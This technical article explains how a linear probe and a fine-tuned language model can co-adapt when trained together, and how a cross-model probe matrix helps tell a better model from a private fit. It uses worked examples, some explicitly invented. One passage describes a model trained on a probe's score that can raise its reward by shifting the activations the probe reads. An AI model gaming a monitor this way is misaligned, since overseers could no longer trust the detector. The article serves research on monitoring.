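# Co-adaptation between probes and fine-tuned models, and the cross-model tests that detect it

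## Probes, fine-tuning and three explanations of a better score

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement in it is false, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to study what language models represent internally, and developers use them to detect things like fabricated facts with little computation. Usually the model is finished before anyone fits a probe to it, but the builders of some recent detectors train the probe and part of the model together. If the pair then scores higher, the model may have improved, the probe may have improved, or the two may have adapted to each other. The last possibility is called co-adaptation. It is a fit between one probe and one model that comes from training them together and disappears when either is replaced with an equally trained counterpart.

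### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its activation or hidden state, often thousands of entries long. A linear probe takes one such vector, h, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entrywise products, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, and b sets the zero point. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 on labelled positive examples and near 0 on negative ones.

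Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without changing it. They also pointed out that fitting a linear classifier with the standard cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. An ordinary fit therefore gets close to the lowest training loss attainable for a given set of activations and labels. This matters for explaining how one linear probe could score better than another.

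Probe designs differ in how they combine scores across the tokens of a text. The simplest, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes it, averages the linear score over all positions. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for invented names, dates and citations, so they score every token and take the highest score within each name or date. Both designs are appealing because they need little extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describe their jailbreak detectors as repurposing computations the model already performs.

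A high probing score shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but leaves open whether the model relies on it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research). The probe may even have learned something that only correlates with the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) expresses probing performance as a function of the probe, the model and the dataset used for each. The score therefore never depends on the model alone, even when the probe and model have not been trained together.

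### AUROC and accuracy at a cutoff

Papers in this literature report both AUROC and accuracy at a fixed cutoff, which respond differently when a model changes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called AUC) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Accuracy at a fixed cutoff is the share of examples whose scores fall on the correct side of a chosen value.

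Suppose three false statements have probe scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true ones have 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine false–true pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. A cutoff of 0.5 sorts five of the six statements correctly. If fine-tuning then shifts the activations so that w·h + b rises by 1.5 for every statement, the order and AUROC stay the same, but all six scores now exceed 0.5. The probe flags every statement, and accuracy falls to a half only because the offset has moved.

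So AUROC is the better guide to whether a direction still works on another model, and performance at a fixed cutoff is the better guide to whether the probe would still work as deployed. Some measures use a cutoff but, like AUROC, are unaffected by a uniform shift in the scores. Obeso and colleagues report one alongside AUROC, recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is the share of fabricated entities the probe catches when the cutoff is set so that one in ten genuine entities is flagged. That cutoff moves with the scores. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) selects its probes mainly by AUROC but also reports precision and recall at a fixed cutoff of 0.7, which a uniform shift would affect.

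### Fine-tuning, adapters and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already exists. It can change every weight, but for large models this is expensive, and much of the work on joint training relies on the cheaper method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small add-on, the adapter. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

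y = Wx + BAx

The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers and B expands them again. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, so the adapter contributes nothing at first and the fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Any later difference in what a probe can read from it therefore comes from training the adapter.

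An adapter trained only to help a detector could spoil the text the model produces. The common safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token t,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

which is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they part. Obeso and colleagues minimise (1 − λ)·L_probe + λ·L_reg, where L_probe is the detector's loss, L_reg is either this divergence or the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the balance between them. The KL penalty constrains outputs only. Two models can give every next token the same probability and still differ in their activations at the layer the probe reads, so a KL divergence near zero does not guarantee that an old probe still fits.

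### Who can adapt to whom

Probes are usually trained *post hoc*. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the usual steps: run the model on labelled text, save the hidden states, freeze the model, fit the classifier, and test it on held-out data. The probe adapts to the model, but the model cannot adapt to the probe. This remains true when probes are attached to a network that is still learning, as long as the gradient (the signal that determines which way each weight moves) is blocked between probe and model, as Alain and Bengio recommend. The model can adapt to the probe only if the probe's errors reach the model's weights, whether or not the two train at the same time.

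*Joint training* uses the probe's errors to update the model as well as the probe. Obeso and colleagues place a linear head about 95% of the way up the model, insert adapters into all the layers before it, and update the head and adapters together. Ordinary fine-tuning for classification is also joint training. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) defines it as training a randomly initialised head simultaneously with the pretrained network. Reward models, which score answers for reinforcement learning, are another familiar example. The one in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) has a single linear output that trains along with an adapter and the body of the network. People rarely call these heads probes or expect to use one on another model, so they seldom ask about co-adaptation.

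One hybrid approach fits the head on the frozen model first, then trains the head and the model together. Joint training therefore starts from a post hoc probe instead of a randomly initialized head.

The remaining arrangement uses a *fixed probe* as a training signal. Prasad and colleagues fit probes that estimate whether a model has properly retracted or corrected a dubious claim, then freeze them and use their scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the weights w and b no longer change, any adaptation occurs in the model.

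How far the model can exploit the probe depends on whose activations the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the base model while it processes the trained model's text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, does the same, explaining that the reward then depends only on the task as written, so the trained model cannot raise it by shifting the activations the probe reads. The trained model can still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly. If the probe instead reads the model under training, that model can raise the reward in both ways.

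Mutual adaptation in the strict sense therefore requires training the probe and the model together. A model trained against a fixed probe may come to suit that probe very well, and the result can look similar from outside, but only the model has adapted.

### Three explanations of one gain

Suppose a team fits a post hoc probe to an unmodified model and gets an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out statements. The team then trains an adapter and a new probe together on the same labels and gets 0.88. The higher score alone is not enough to tell what improved.

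The better score may come from a change in the model. The adapter may have moved the activations for true and false statements further apart, which would help any competent probe. If so, a probe trained elsewhere should also score higher on the fine-tuned model, as long as its direction is roughly right, and the jointly trained probe should lose its advantage on the base model.

The score may have risen because the probe improved. Joint training may have found a better w, one that would also work better on the base model. If so, the jointly trained probe should score above 0.80 when moved to the base model, where the post hoc probe scores 0.80. Convexity makes this explanation less likely. If the post hoc probe used the same labels, layer and loss, and its fit converged, no other linear probe can have a lower training loss on those activations, so a better w must owe its advantage to generalising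 better to new examples. In practice the comparison is often looser, because the two probes used different losses or amounts of data, or because the post hoc fit was stopped early.

Another possible explanation is that the head and the adapter have adapted to each other. For example, two runs of the same recipe might differ only in their random seed. In one run, the adapter pushes false statements along a certain direction, and the head learns to read that direction. In the other, the adapter and head use a different direction that works equally well. Each head might score 0.88 on its own run's model. If each head read the other run's model instead, both scores would drop, even though both runs used the same training, because the gain depends on pairing each head with the adapter it was trained with.

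Moving the jointly trained probe to the base model does not distinguish a better model from a private fit, because both predict a lower score there. Testing against the equally trained counterpart does, because a probe from the other run should benefit from a general improvement in the model but not from a private fit. The cross-model probe matrix covers all these comparisons by scoring every probe on every model.

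A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model with the same labels. It can usually learn an encoding specific to one training run as easily as one that other runs share. If the refitted probe also reaches 0.88, the information is present in linear form, but another run might still have put it in a different place.

Probes can also fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to joint training. Barez and colleagues observe that checkpoints of a single model may encode features in different bases, so a probe from one checkpoint degrades on another. This is representational drift, in which the information moves without any probe being involved. Even drift can be too specific a diagnosis. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which examines prompts that researchers had adapted to a task, warns that failed transfer does not by itself identify a mechanism specific to the adaptation,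 because padding a prompt to the same length also made probes transfer worse.

The three explanations can also all be partly true, which raises the matter of how to divide a gain between model, probe and pairing.

For someone who always deploys the probe and model together, the explanation for the better score may not matter much. An AUROC of 0.88 on held-out data still measures how well the pair performs, even if the probe works only with that model. The explanation starts to matter when either one changes. Developers update models often, and if the old probe works on the new model, they don't need to collect new labels or fit a new probe. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which maps different models into a shared space of activations, tests a demanding form of reuse, in which the probe is applied unchanged to a new model, with no training or calibration specific to that model. Prasad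 and colleagues have a more immediate reason to care. If their reward probes work on the trained model's own activations, they don't need to keep the base model in memory too, which would double the number of parameters they host.

Which explanation is correct also affects what a paper can claim. A paper can safely report that a detector made of an adapter and a head reaches 0.88 under any of the three explanations. To claim that fine-tuning made the model represent falsehood more clearly, it needs evidence from probes that did not train with the model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) avoids the issue by treating the adapter as part of the probe, so that the whole apparatus is one larger probe on a frozen model and there is no improved model to explain. This is reasonable if the adapted weights are used only for detection. When the same weights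 also generate the text, as in the streaming detectors of Obeso and colleagues, the adapter has changed the model that users talk to, and it is a factual question whether that model now represents the property better.

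## How joint training can fit a probe and a model to each other

In joint training, each update to the probe or the model depends on the other's current weights. Training can therefore build a random feature of one run's starting point into both.

### One training step

Take a labelled statement with y = 1 if it is false and y = 0 if it is true. The standard cross-entropy loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), with p = σ(w·h + b)

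and its gradients at the activation and at the probe are

∂L/∂h = (p − y)w

∂L/∂w = (p − y)h

Gradient descent steps against both gradients. If the probe scores a false statement too low, p − y is negative, so the step against the first gradient moves the activation h further along w, and the step against the second adds a positive multiple of h to w. Joint training therefore moves the model's activations along the probe's current direction while turning the probe towards the model's current activations. Training a probe post hoc uses only the second gradient, and training a model against a fixed probe uses only the first.

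A small example shows how joint training can fit a model to one particular probe. Suppose activations have two entries, and the base model gives (1, 0) for a false statement and (−1, 0) for a true one, so only the first axis carries information about truth. The probe starts at random with w = (0.1, 0.5) and b = 0. It scores the false statement at 0.1, which gives a probability p of about 0.525 that the statement is false. If the activations could move freely, a gradient step of size 1 would shift this one by 0.475 × (0.1, 0.5), to about (1.05, 0.24), and shift the true statement's activation by the same amount in the opposite direction. The same size of step on the probe, averaged over both statements, would move w to about (0.575, 0.5). The second axis would then carry information about truth only because the random probe happened to have a large weight there.

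Suppose another run starts from (0.1, −0.5). It ends with the same numbers, but with the signs on the second axis reversed. Each probe scores the false statement at 0.72 on its own model, 0.575 on the base model and only 0.48 on the other run's model. Every combination still classifies both statements correctly, so the margin shrinks but AUROC has not yet fallen. More training doesn't remove this loss of margin in this example, because it turns both the activation and the probe towards (1.1, 0.5) in one run and (1.1, −0.5) in the other.

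In a real network the activations can't move freely, because a weight change that moves one of them also moves others. Ren, Bae and colleagues work this out for fine-tuning in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023). For a linear probe with one output, their result says that a small step of size η on N examples changes the activation of example j by approximately

(η/N) Σₙ Kⱼₙ w (yₙ − pₙ)

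The matrix Kⱼₙ describes how strongly an update made for example n carries over to example j. It can also turn the activations' movement away from w, so the network's existing structure partly determines where they go. The last factor is the prediction error, which the paper calls energy. When the probe already predicts well, this error is small and the activations barely move.

### The two-layer linear case

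In a simple enough model, the coupling between the two updates can be written as an exact law. Let h = Ax, where x is the input and A a weight matrix, so that the score is w·(Ax), and let r stand for the average of (p − y)x over the training data. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, and with no penalty terms,

dA/dt = −wrᵀ

dw/dt = −Ar

The product rule then gives

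d(AAᵀ)/dt = −w(Ar)ᵀ − (Ar)wᵀ

d(wwᵀ)/dt = −(Ar)wᵀ − w(Ar)ᵀ

The two right-hand sides are equal, so AAᵀ − wwᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training. *Noether* (2021), a paper on such conserved quantities, credits the first proof to *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), which analyzed fully linear networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) showed that the rest of the network can be nonlinear, as long as there is no nonlinearity between the two layers.

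With a subscript 0 for the start of training and T for the end, the law becomes

A_T A_Tᵀ = A₀A₀ᵀ + w_T w_Tᵀ − w₀w₀ᵀ

If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one), AAᵀ is the second-moment matrix of the activations. For any unit vector u, uᵀAAᵀu is then the mean squared activation along u, and training changes it by (u·w_T)² − (u·w₀)². It doesn't change in directions perpendicular to both the old and the new probe. As the probe grows, the model's activations therefore spread out along the probe's final direction, by an amount set by that growth. If the probe grows from length 0.1 to length 2, for example, the mean squared activation along its final direction rises by about 4.

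The law determines how much the activations vary in each direction, but not which inputs cause the variation. If the probe turns to some direction midway through training and then away from it, the activations' spread in that direction returns to its old value, but different inputs may now cause it.

The starting scale matters a great deal. If A and w both start near zero, as they might in training from scratch, AAᵀ stays close to wwᵀ and the activations come to vary almost only along the probe's direction. In a pretrained model, A₀A₀ᵀ remains in the sum as a fixed term, so the part specific to one probe matters only to the extent that wwᵀ is large relative to that term.

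### Where the law stops holding

Language models don't meet the assumptions in several ways. Du and colleagues find that with a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) between the layers, gradient flow conserves much less. For each neuron, it conserves the difference between the squared sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights.

Skip connections break the cancellation even without a nonlinearity. In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input x, so a probe usually reads h = x + Um, where m is computed inside the block and U is the block's last weight matrix. The probe's gradient then contains a term from x, which does not pass through U, and that term is left uncancelled. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves a related result for residual image networks, that no conserved quantity depends only on the two matrices on either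 side of a skip connection.

With an adapter, the layer becomes h = Wx + BCx, where W is frozen and C is the compressing matrix (the letter A is already in use). Because W is frozen, the conservation law no longer relates the probe's weights to those of the whole layer. The conserved quantity is instead CCᵀ − BᵀB, which relates the adapter's two matrices to each other. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025) uses the same quantity in its analysis of matrix factorisation.

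A KL penalty adds a gradient that reaches the model without passing through the probe, so the two rates of change no longer match. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step. A theorem by Marcotte and colleagues implies that if both layers have the same decay rate λ, AAᵀ − wwᵀ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Enough decay would therefore erase the pretrained term as well, leaving only the part that matches the probe. This is less of a concern with an adapter, because the decay normally applies to the added weights and not to the frozen ones.

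Real training also takes finite steps. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent with bounded gradients, Marcotte and colleagues bound the expected error by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, so at a constant step size the bound grows with the number of steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives corrected equations that include weight decay and finite learning rates, and finds that they match the training of an image network, VGG-16, almost perfectly. But Adam, the usual kind of optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's update separately, and in numerical tests on a simplified version, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity for two linear layers unless each layer is a single number.

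The exact law therefore helps explain the mechanism, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular language model will co-adapt. The gradient (p − y)w applies more generally, because the probe's loss contributes it at the probed layer in all of these cases, however it then affects the layers below.

### Many coordinate systems, one set of scores

For any invertible matrix M, replacing h by Mh and w by M⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of M times w) leaves the score as it was:

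(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w·h

The probe's loss is the same for both versions, so it doesn't push training toward either. If M exchanges the two axes, for example, one run could have h = (2, 0) and w = (1, 0), and the other h = (0, 2) and w = (0, 1). Each probe gives a score of 2 on its own model and 0 on the other. If M instead only doubles the activations and halves the probe's weights, a probe moved to the other model keeps its AUROC but may need a new cutoff.

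The starting point and the path of training determine which version a run ends up with. In the two-layer case, if one run starts from a rotated copy of another's weights, gradient flow preserves the rotation throughout training. Nothing aligns the coordinates of models that start from independent random weights, so researchers who want to move features between them generally have to learn a map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains such a map between language models of the same family. Computation can then begin in one model and finish in the other, with next-token predictions close to those of the original. The models differ in width, so some map would have been necessary anyway, but the map's success suggests that much of the difference between the models is in their coordinates rather than their content.

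### Co-adapted layers in image networks

The idea that jointly trained parts of a network may depend on each other predates the probing of language models. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer image classifier on half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then copied and froze its first n layers, reset the layers above to random weights, and trained those upper layers on the same data.

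The original network classified 62.5% of the test images correctly. Copying and freezing its first one or two layers, then retraining the layers above, did not lower accuracy. Freezing the first three to six layers did, most of all at four and five, even though the frozen layers had already supported a good solution to the same task. The paper attributes the drop to "fragile co-adapted features" in neighbouring layers, which the upper layers could not relearn alone. When the copied layers were trained too, accuracy no longer dropped.

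The co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found between network layers is weaker evidence about probes than the shared term suggests. They retrained the upper layers instead of swapping in layers from another run, so their test detects only a fit that is hard to relearn. If the layers had fit each other in an arbitrary way that new layers could easily learn, accuracy would have recovered and the test would have missed the fit. Accuracy did nearly recover near the output, where only one or two layers had to be relearned. A linear probe should be even easier to relearn, because fitting it is a convex problem.

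### Fitting the probe before the model

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied how an untrained head affects a good pretrained model. They compared three methods on image classifiers: training only a linear head, fine-tuning everything from a random head, and fitting the head before fine-tuning everything. The table gives average accuracy on test images like the training data and on ten sets that differ from it, such as photographs when the model was trained on sketches.

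| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Their explanation starts from the gradient described above. A random head makes large errors, which move the features of the training inputs in directions unrelated to the task. In their two-layer linear model, inputs perpendicular to all the training data keep their old features. The head is fitted to the changed features, so it makes errors on the unchanged ones. The proof uses the fact that AAᵀ − wwᵀ stays constant during training. A random head has to change a lot to become a good one, so the features of the training data have to change too. If the pretrained features are perfect, starting from a random head leaves some error on shifted data throughout training, whereas starting from a head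 fitted beforehand leaves none.

Measurements on one of the image sets agree with this in direction. Fine-tuning from a random head moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. When the head was fitted first, they moved by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The difference between familiar and shifted images is modest, however, and *Lipsum-FT* (2024) did not reproduce it when fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. In CLIP, the features of shifted images moved about as much as those of familiar ones, and on one benchmark they moved more. Uneven distortion therefore probably does not explain the loss of accuracy in general. The drop in overall movement when the head starts out fitted is more important for co-adaptation.

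Later work found the same drop in a language model. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text model, on 13 classification datasets. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, training an adapter moved the feature vectors by a distance of 10.6 when the head started out random and 4.6 when it was fitted first. Fitting the head first makes the initial errors smaller, which is part of the reason. Tomihari and Sato add that it lengthens the head, from a norm of 0.8 to 31 on RTE. A longer w gives the activations larger gradients, but each unit of movement also changes the score by more, so the activations need to move less to correct an error. When they rescaled the heads before fine-tuning, longer heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.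 Their theory covers a single pass through the data and assumes that the network behaves almost linearly around its starting point, so it may describe long fine-tuning poorly.

Ren and colleagues tested whether heads remained interchangeable. They took a small network pretrained on images of handwritten digits, fitted its head for seven different lengths of time, and fine-tuned each version to convergence. They then tested all 49 pairings of head and network without further training. Networks that began fine-tuning with an untrained or barely trained head worked badly with the other heads. Where the head had been fitted for longer, the mismatch almost vanished. This is close to what the gradient account predicts, although the seven runs differed in how they were trained, so the mismatches are not due to chance alone. The network was also very small, and a model with billions of weights may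 not behave the same way.

If the probe is fitted first and already classifies every training example with near certainty, almost no error remains to improve the model. Ren and colleagues got better validation accuracy on one image task by stopping the head's training early, and they recommend this whenever the pretrained features need to change. A team that wants both a more readable model and a portable probe may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

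Few theoretical results yet cover the common case of a new random head on a pretrained language model. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) notes that earlier results don't directly apply to this mix of random and non-random starting weights, and derives bounds for very wide networks.

### What else keeps separate runs compatible

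Two fine-tuning runs on the same base model begin with identical activations, which is probably the main reason their probes remain interchangeable. Researchers have joined layers from related models without training a translation between them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, connected the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and the combination worked well enough to show where in the network fine-tuning had changed the model's answers. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) put the middle layers of a model fine-tuned on mathematics between the outer layers of one fine-tuned on another language. The researchers had expected to need a buffer of averaged weights at each join, but found no significant benefit from it. They think this is because fine-tuning was short and left the two sets of activations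 close together.

Compatibility may depend on layer depth. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) compared the weight changes in six models fine-tuned from one base, each in a different language. The changes largely shared a direction in the middle layers but diverged in the early and late layers. This divergence may reflect the languages more than chance, so it is only weak evidence about runs that differ only in their random seed. The detectors of Obeso and colleagues read the model near the top, where this evidence gives less reason to expect compatibility than in the middle layers.

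Probe directions can also differ between models with a common origin. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions at successive training stages of the Olmo models, for a property related to whether the model is being tested. The directions were almost identical across the three post-trained stages, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, but the base model's direction was markedly different.

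The KL penalty helps keep M from changing the coordinates of its activations, which the probe's own loss doesn't do. The layers above the probe read the same activations, so they have to undo any such change or the generated text will get worse. In the recipe of Obeso and colleagues, the adapters sit only below the probe, so the layers above it stay frozen and can't compensate. Most changes of coordinates should then raise the KL divergence. The exceptions are changes along directions that the upper layers hardly use, where an encoding specific to M and its probe would raise the divergence by almost nothing.

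Low-rank adapters offer only limited protection against co-adaptation, because a small rank limits how many directions an adapter can write to but not which ones. If the adapter sits at the probed layer and B starts at zero, the first gradient step sets B to −ηw(Cr)ᵀ, whose columns are all multiples of the probe's current direction, w. This holds at any rank, and for an untrained probe w is random. Tomihari and Sato's analysis of a linear model also suggests that low rank offers limited protection. In their approximation, the feature-changing part of adapter training is nearly a rescaled copy of that in full fine-tuning. The scale can be small enough to matter, especially early in training, but a private convention needs only one direction, which even a rank-one adapter has.

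## The cross-model probe matrix and how to read it

If a probe and a model have co-adapted, the probe should score worse on other models, and other probes should score worse on that model. The cross-model probe matrix puts these scores in one table. Entry S(i, j) is the score, usually the AUROC, of model i's probe on model j's activations. Entries with i = j are the matched cells, and the others are the swapped cells. Every entry uses the same held-out texts, layer and token positions, so entries in the same row differ only in the model, and entries in the same column differ only in the probe.

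### Filling in the smallest matrix

The smallest matrix compares a base model B with a fine-tuned model F:

1. Fit a post hoc probe to B on labelled training texts.
2. Starting from B, train F and its own probe together on the same texts and labels, with the probe at the same layer as B's.
3. Run labelled texts that neither probe trained on through both models, and save the activations.
4. Score both probes on both sets of activations.

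The four scores are S(B, B), S(B, F), S(F, B) and S(F, F). If F is B with an adapter, switching the adapter off recovers B, so one copy of the weights is enough to compute all four.

The probes must stay as they were in the last step, including their preprocessing. Many probes first standardise the activations by subtracting an average from each entry and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed from the probe's training data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to later models built on them, and kept the base model's averages and standard deviations along with the probe's weights. Recomputing these numbers on the new model would partly refit the probe, which could hide some of the change the swap is meant to detect.

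The input format can also differ between models unintentionally. Chat models normally take input with special markers around the user's message, while base models don't. Tsatsos gave every model the raw prompt so that a base model and its successors processed the same tokens, but the chat models then ran outside their usual format.

The choice of token positions can also change the result. Laubrock studied how further training changes a model's judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the activations that carried this change from the middle layers onward were at positions after the text, such as the question, rather than in the text itself. A matrix built from the text's tokens might therefore show easy transfer between two checkpoints even if one built from the answer position would not.

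### Model effect, probe effect and interaction

The *model effect* is the change in the base probe's score when it moves from B to F:

model effect = S(B, F) − S(B, B)

The *probe effect* is the change in score on the base model when the jointly trained probe replaces the base probe:

probe effect = S(F, B) − S(B, B)

If the gain from a better model and the gain from a better probe simply added up, S(F, F) would equal S(B, B) plus both effects. The *interaction* is the difference between the actual score and that sum:

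interaction = S(F, F) + S(B, B) − S(F, B) − S(B, F)

Regrouping the same four terms as [S(F, F) − S(B, F)] − [S(F, B) − S(B, B)] gives the joint probe's advantage over the base probe on F minus its advantage on B. This difference doesn't change if fine-tuning makes F easier to read by the same amount for both probes, or if the joint probe improves by the same amount on both models.

The table gives two invented results. In both, the original pair scores 0.80 and the jointly trained pair scores 0.90, so a paper that reported only these matched scores would describe both results the same way.

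| Invented result | Base probe on B | Base probe on F | Joint probe on B | Joint probe on F | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High transfer | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Low transfer | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

In the high-transfer result, the model effect is 0.08 and the probe effect is 0.01. Together they predict 0.89 for the joint pair, only 0.01 below its actual score. A probe that had no part in the fine-tuning gets most of the gain, so the model did become easier to read.

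In the low-transfer result, the model effect is −0.01 and the probe effect is −0.18, which together predict a score of 0.61. The joint pair scores 0.90, and the extra 0.29 appears only when F's probe is applied to F.

### Why a large interaction is not proof

Co-adaptation could produce the low-transfer result. If the adapter and the joint probe learned to use a direction specific to them, the base probe would give that direction little weight and gain nothing on F. Activations on B might vary along the same direction for reasons unrelated to truth, so the joint probe would do badly on B.

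The base probe loses almost nothing on F, so the old encoding is still there and the joint probe mostly reads something else. But this new encoding isn't necessarily specific to this run. Perhaps the base model already computes something useful in its lower layers and the adapter only has to pass it upward, so every joint run on these labels would add the same encoding in the same place. The joint probe would then fail on B but work on any other model trained the same way. Or ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts might have added the encoding without any probe. Testing on B can't distinguish these possibilities from co-adaptation, because B hasn't had training comparable to F's.

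Large interactions can occur even when no probe and model have trained together. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models from different developers with the same width and number of layers. Ordinary probes swapped between them had an average AUROC of 0.480 on trivia tasks, compared with 0.966 for probes on their own models. Putting these averages into the formula gives an interaction of about 0.97, close to the maximum possible when transfer is at chance. When the probes instead read activations expressed relative to a shared set of anchors, the swapped AUROC rose to 0.940. The large interaction is therefore not evidence of joint training, because it arose from the models representing similar information in different coordinates.

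Models that share a base start out with the same coordinates, so the matrix is much more informative for them. But probes can still generalise poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version, as Leask and Al Moubayed describe in their work on breaking probe directions down into sums of model activations.

### Adding more models

It helps to add a model G, fine-tuned from B on the same texts, with the same kind of adapter and for the same number of steps, but without the probe's loss. For example, G could learn to predict the next token in those texts and then get a post hoc probe. The interaction between B and G shows how far fine-tuning alone can separate two models. If this interaction is also about 0.29, joint training isn't needed to explain the low-transfer result. If it is near zero, the probe's loss probably matters, but its effect might still be the same in every run.

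Repeating the joint run with different random seeds supplies the equally trained counterparts. Suppose two such runs each have a matched score of 0.90. If each probe scores 0.89 on the other run's model, their interaction is only 0.02, and whatever the joint runs added is mostly in the same place in both models. If each scores 0.65, the interaction is 0.50 and the fit is specific to each run. That specificity could still come from drift that varies between seeds with or without a probe, so G needs several seeds as well.

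For K joint runs, every pair has its own interaction, and the average over all pairs has a simple form:

average interaction = 2 × (mean matched score − mean swapped score)

Differences in overall quality between runs cancel out here too, because every probe and every model appears equally often in the swapped cells. With B, G and three joint runs, the full matrix has 25 cells, of which five are matched. Scoring them takes little compute, since each model processes the test texts only once. Most of the compute goes into training the extra models. A refitted probe for F adds one row and doesn't require a new model.

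### What each pattern leaves open

The table lists some common patterns in a matrix made of B, G and several joint runs. "Low" means well below the matched score on the same model, by more than the measurement error.

| Pattern | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Both probes score higher on F than on B, by similar amounts | The property became easier to read along a direction that both probes use |
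| The joint probe beats the base probe by a similar amount on B and F, and neither gains from moving to F | The joint run found a better probe, perhaps because it used more data or another loss |
| The base probe keeps its score on F, but the joint probe is low on B | F kept the old encoding and gained another one, which may be private, common to all joint runs, or a result of ordinary fine-tuning |
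| The joint probe works on B, but the base probe is low on F | Fine-tuning disturbed something that the base probe depends on and the joint probe doesn't |
| Both swapped cells between B and F are low | The encoding moved, through co-adaptation, through a change common to all joint runs, or through drift that needs no probe |
| Swapped cells between B and G are low as well | Ordinary fine-tuning already moves the encoding, and co-adaptation may add to this |
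| Swapped cells between B and the joint runs are low, but the joint runs' probes work on each other's models | All joint runs made much the same change, so little of the fit is private |
| The joint runs' probes are low on each other's models | Co-adaptation, or drift that differs from seed to seed |
| Matched cells are lower than swapped cells | Noise, a ceiling on the scores, or a probe that learned to ignore the property on its own model |

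A report should include all four scores because the interaction alone doesn't show whether transfer is one-sided. In the low-transfer result, the base probe scores 0.79 on F and the joint probe scores 0.62 on B. If those two scores were 0.70 and 0.71, the interaction would still be 0.29, but the base probe would have lost 0.10 by moving to F. The old encoding would then have been damaged or moved, whereas in the low-transfer result it survived. This difference matters to a developer who wants to keep using an old probe after an update.

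The reverse case, in which only the base probe fails, can occur when fine-tuning teaches the model to represent something irrelevant, such as the formality of the text, partly along the base probe's direction. The base probe's scores on F then vary with formality as well as truth. The joint probe has learned a different direction that works on both F and B.

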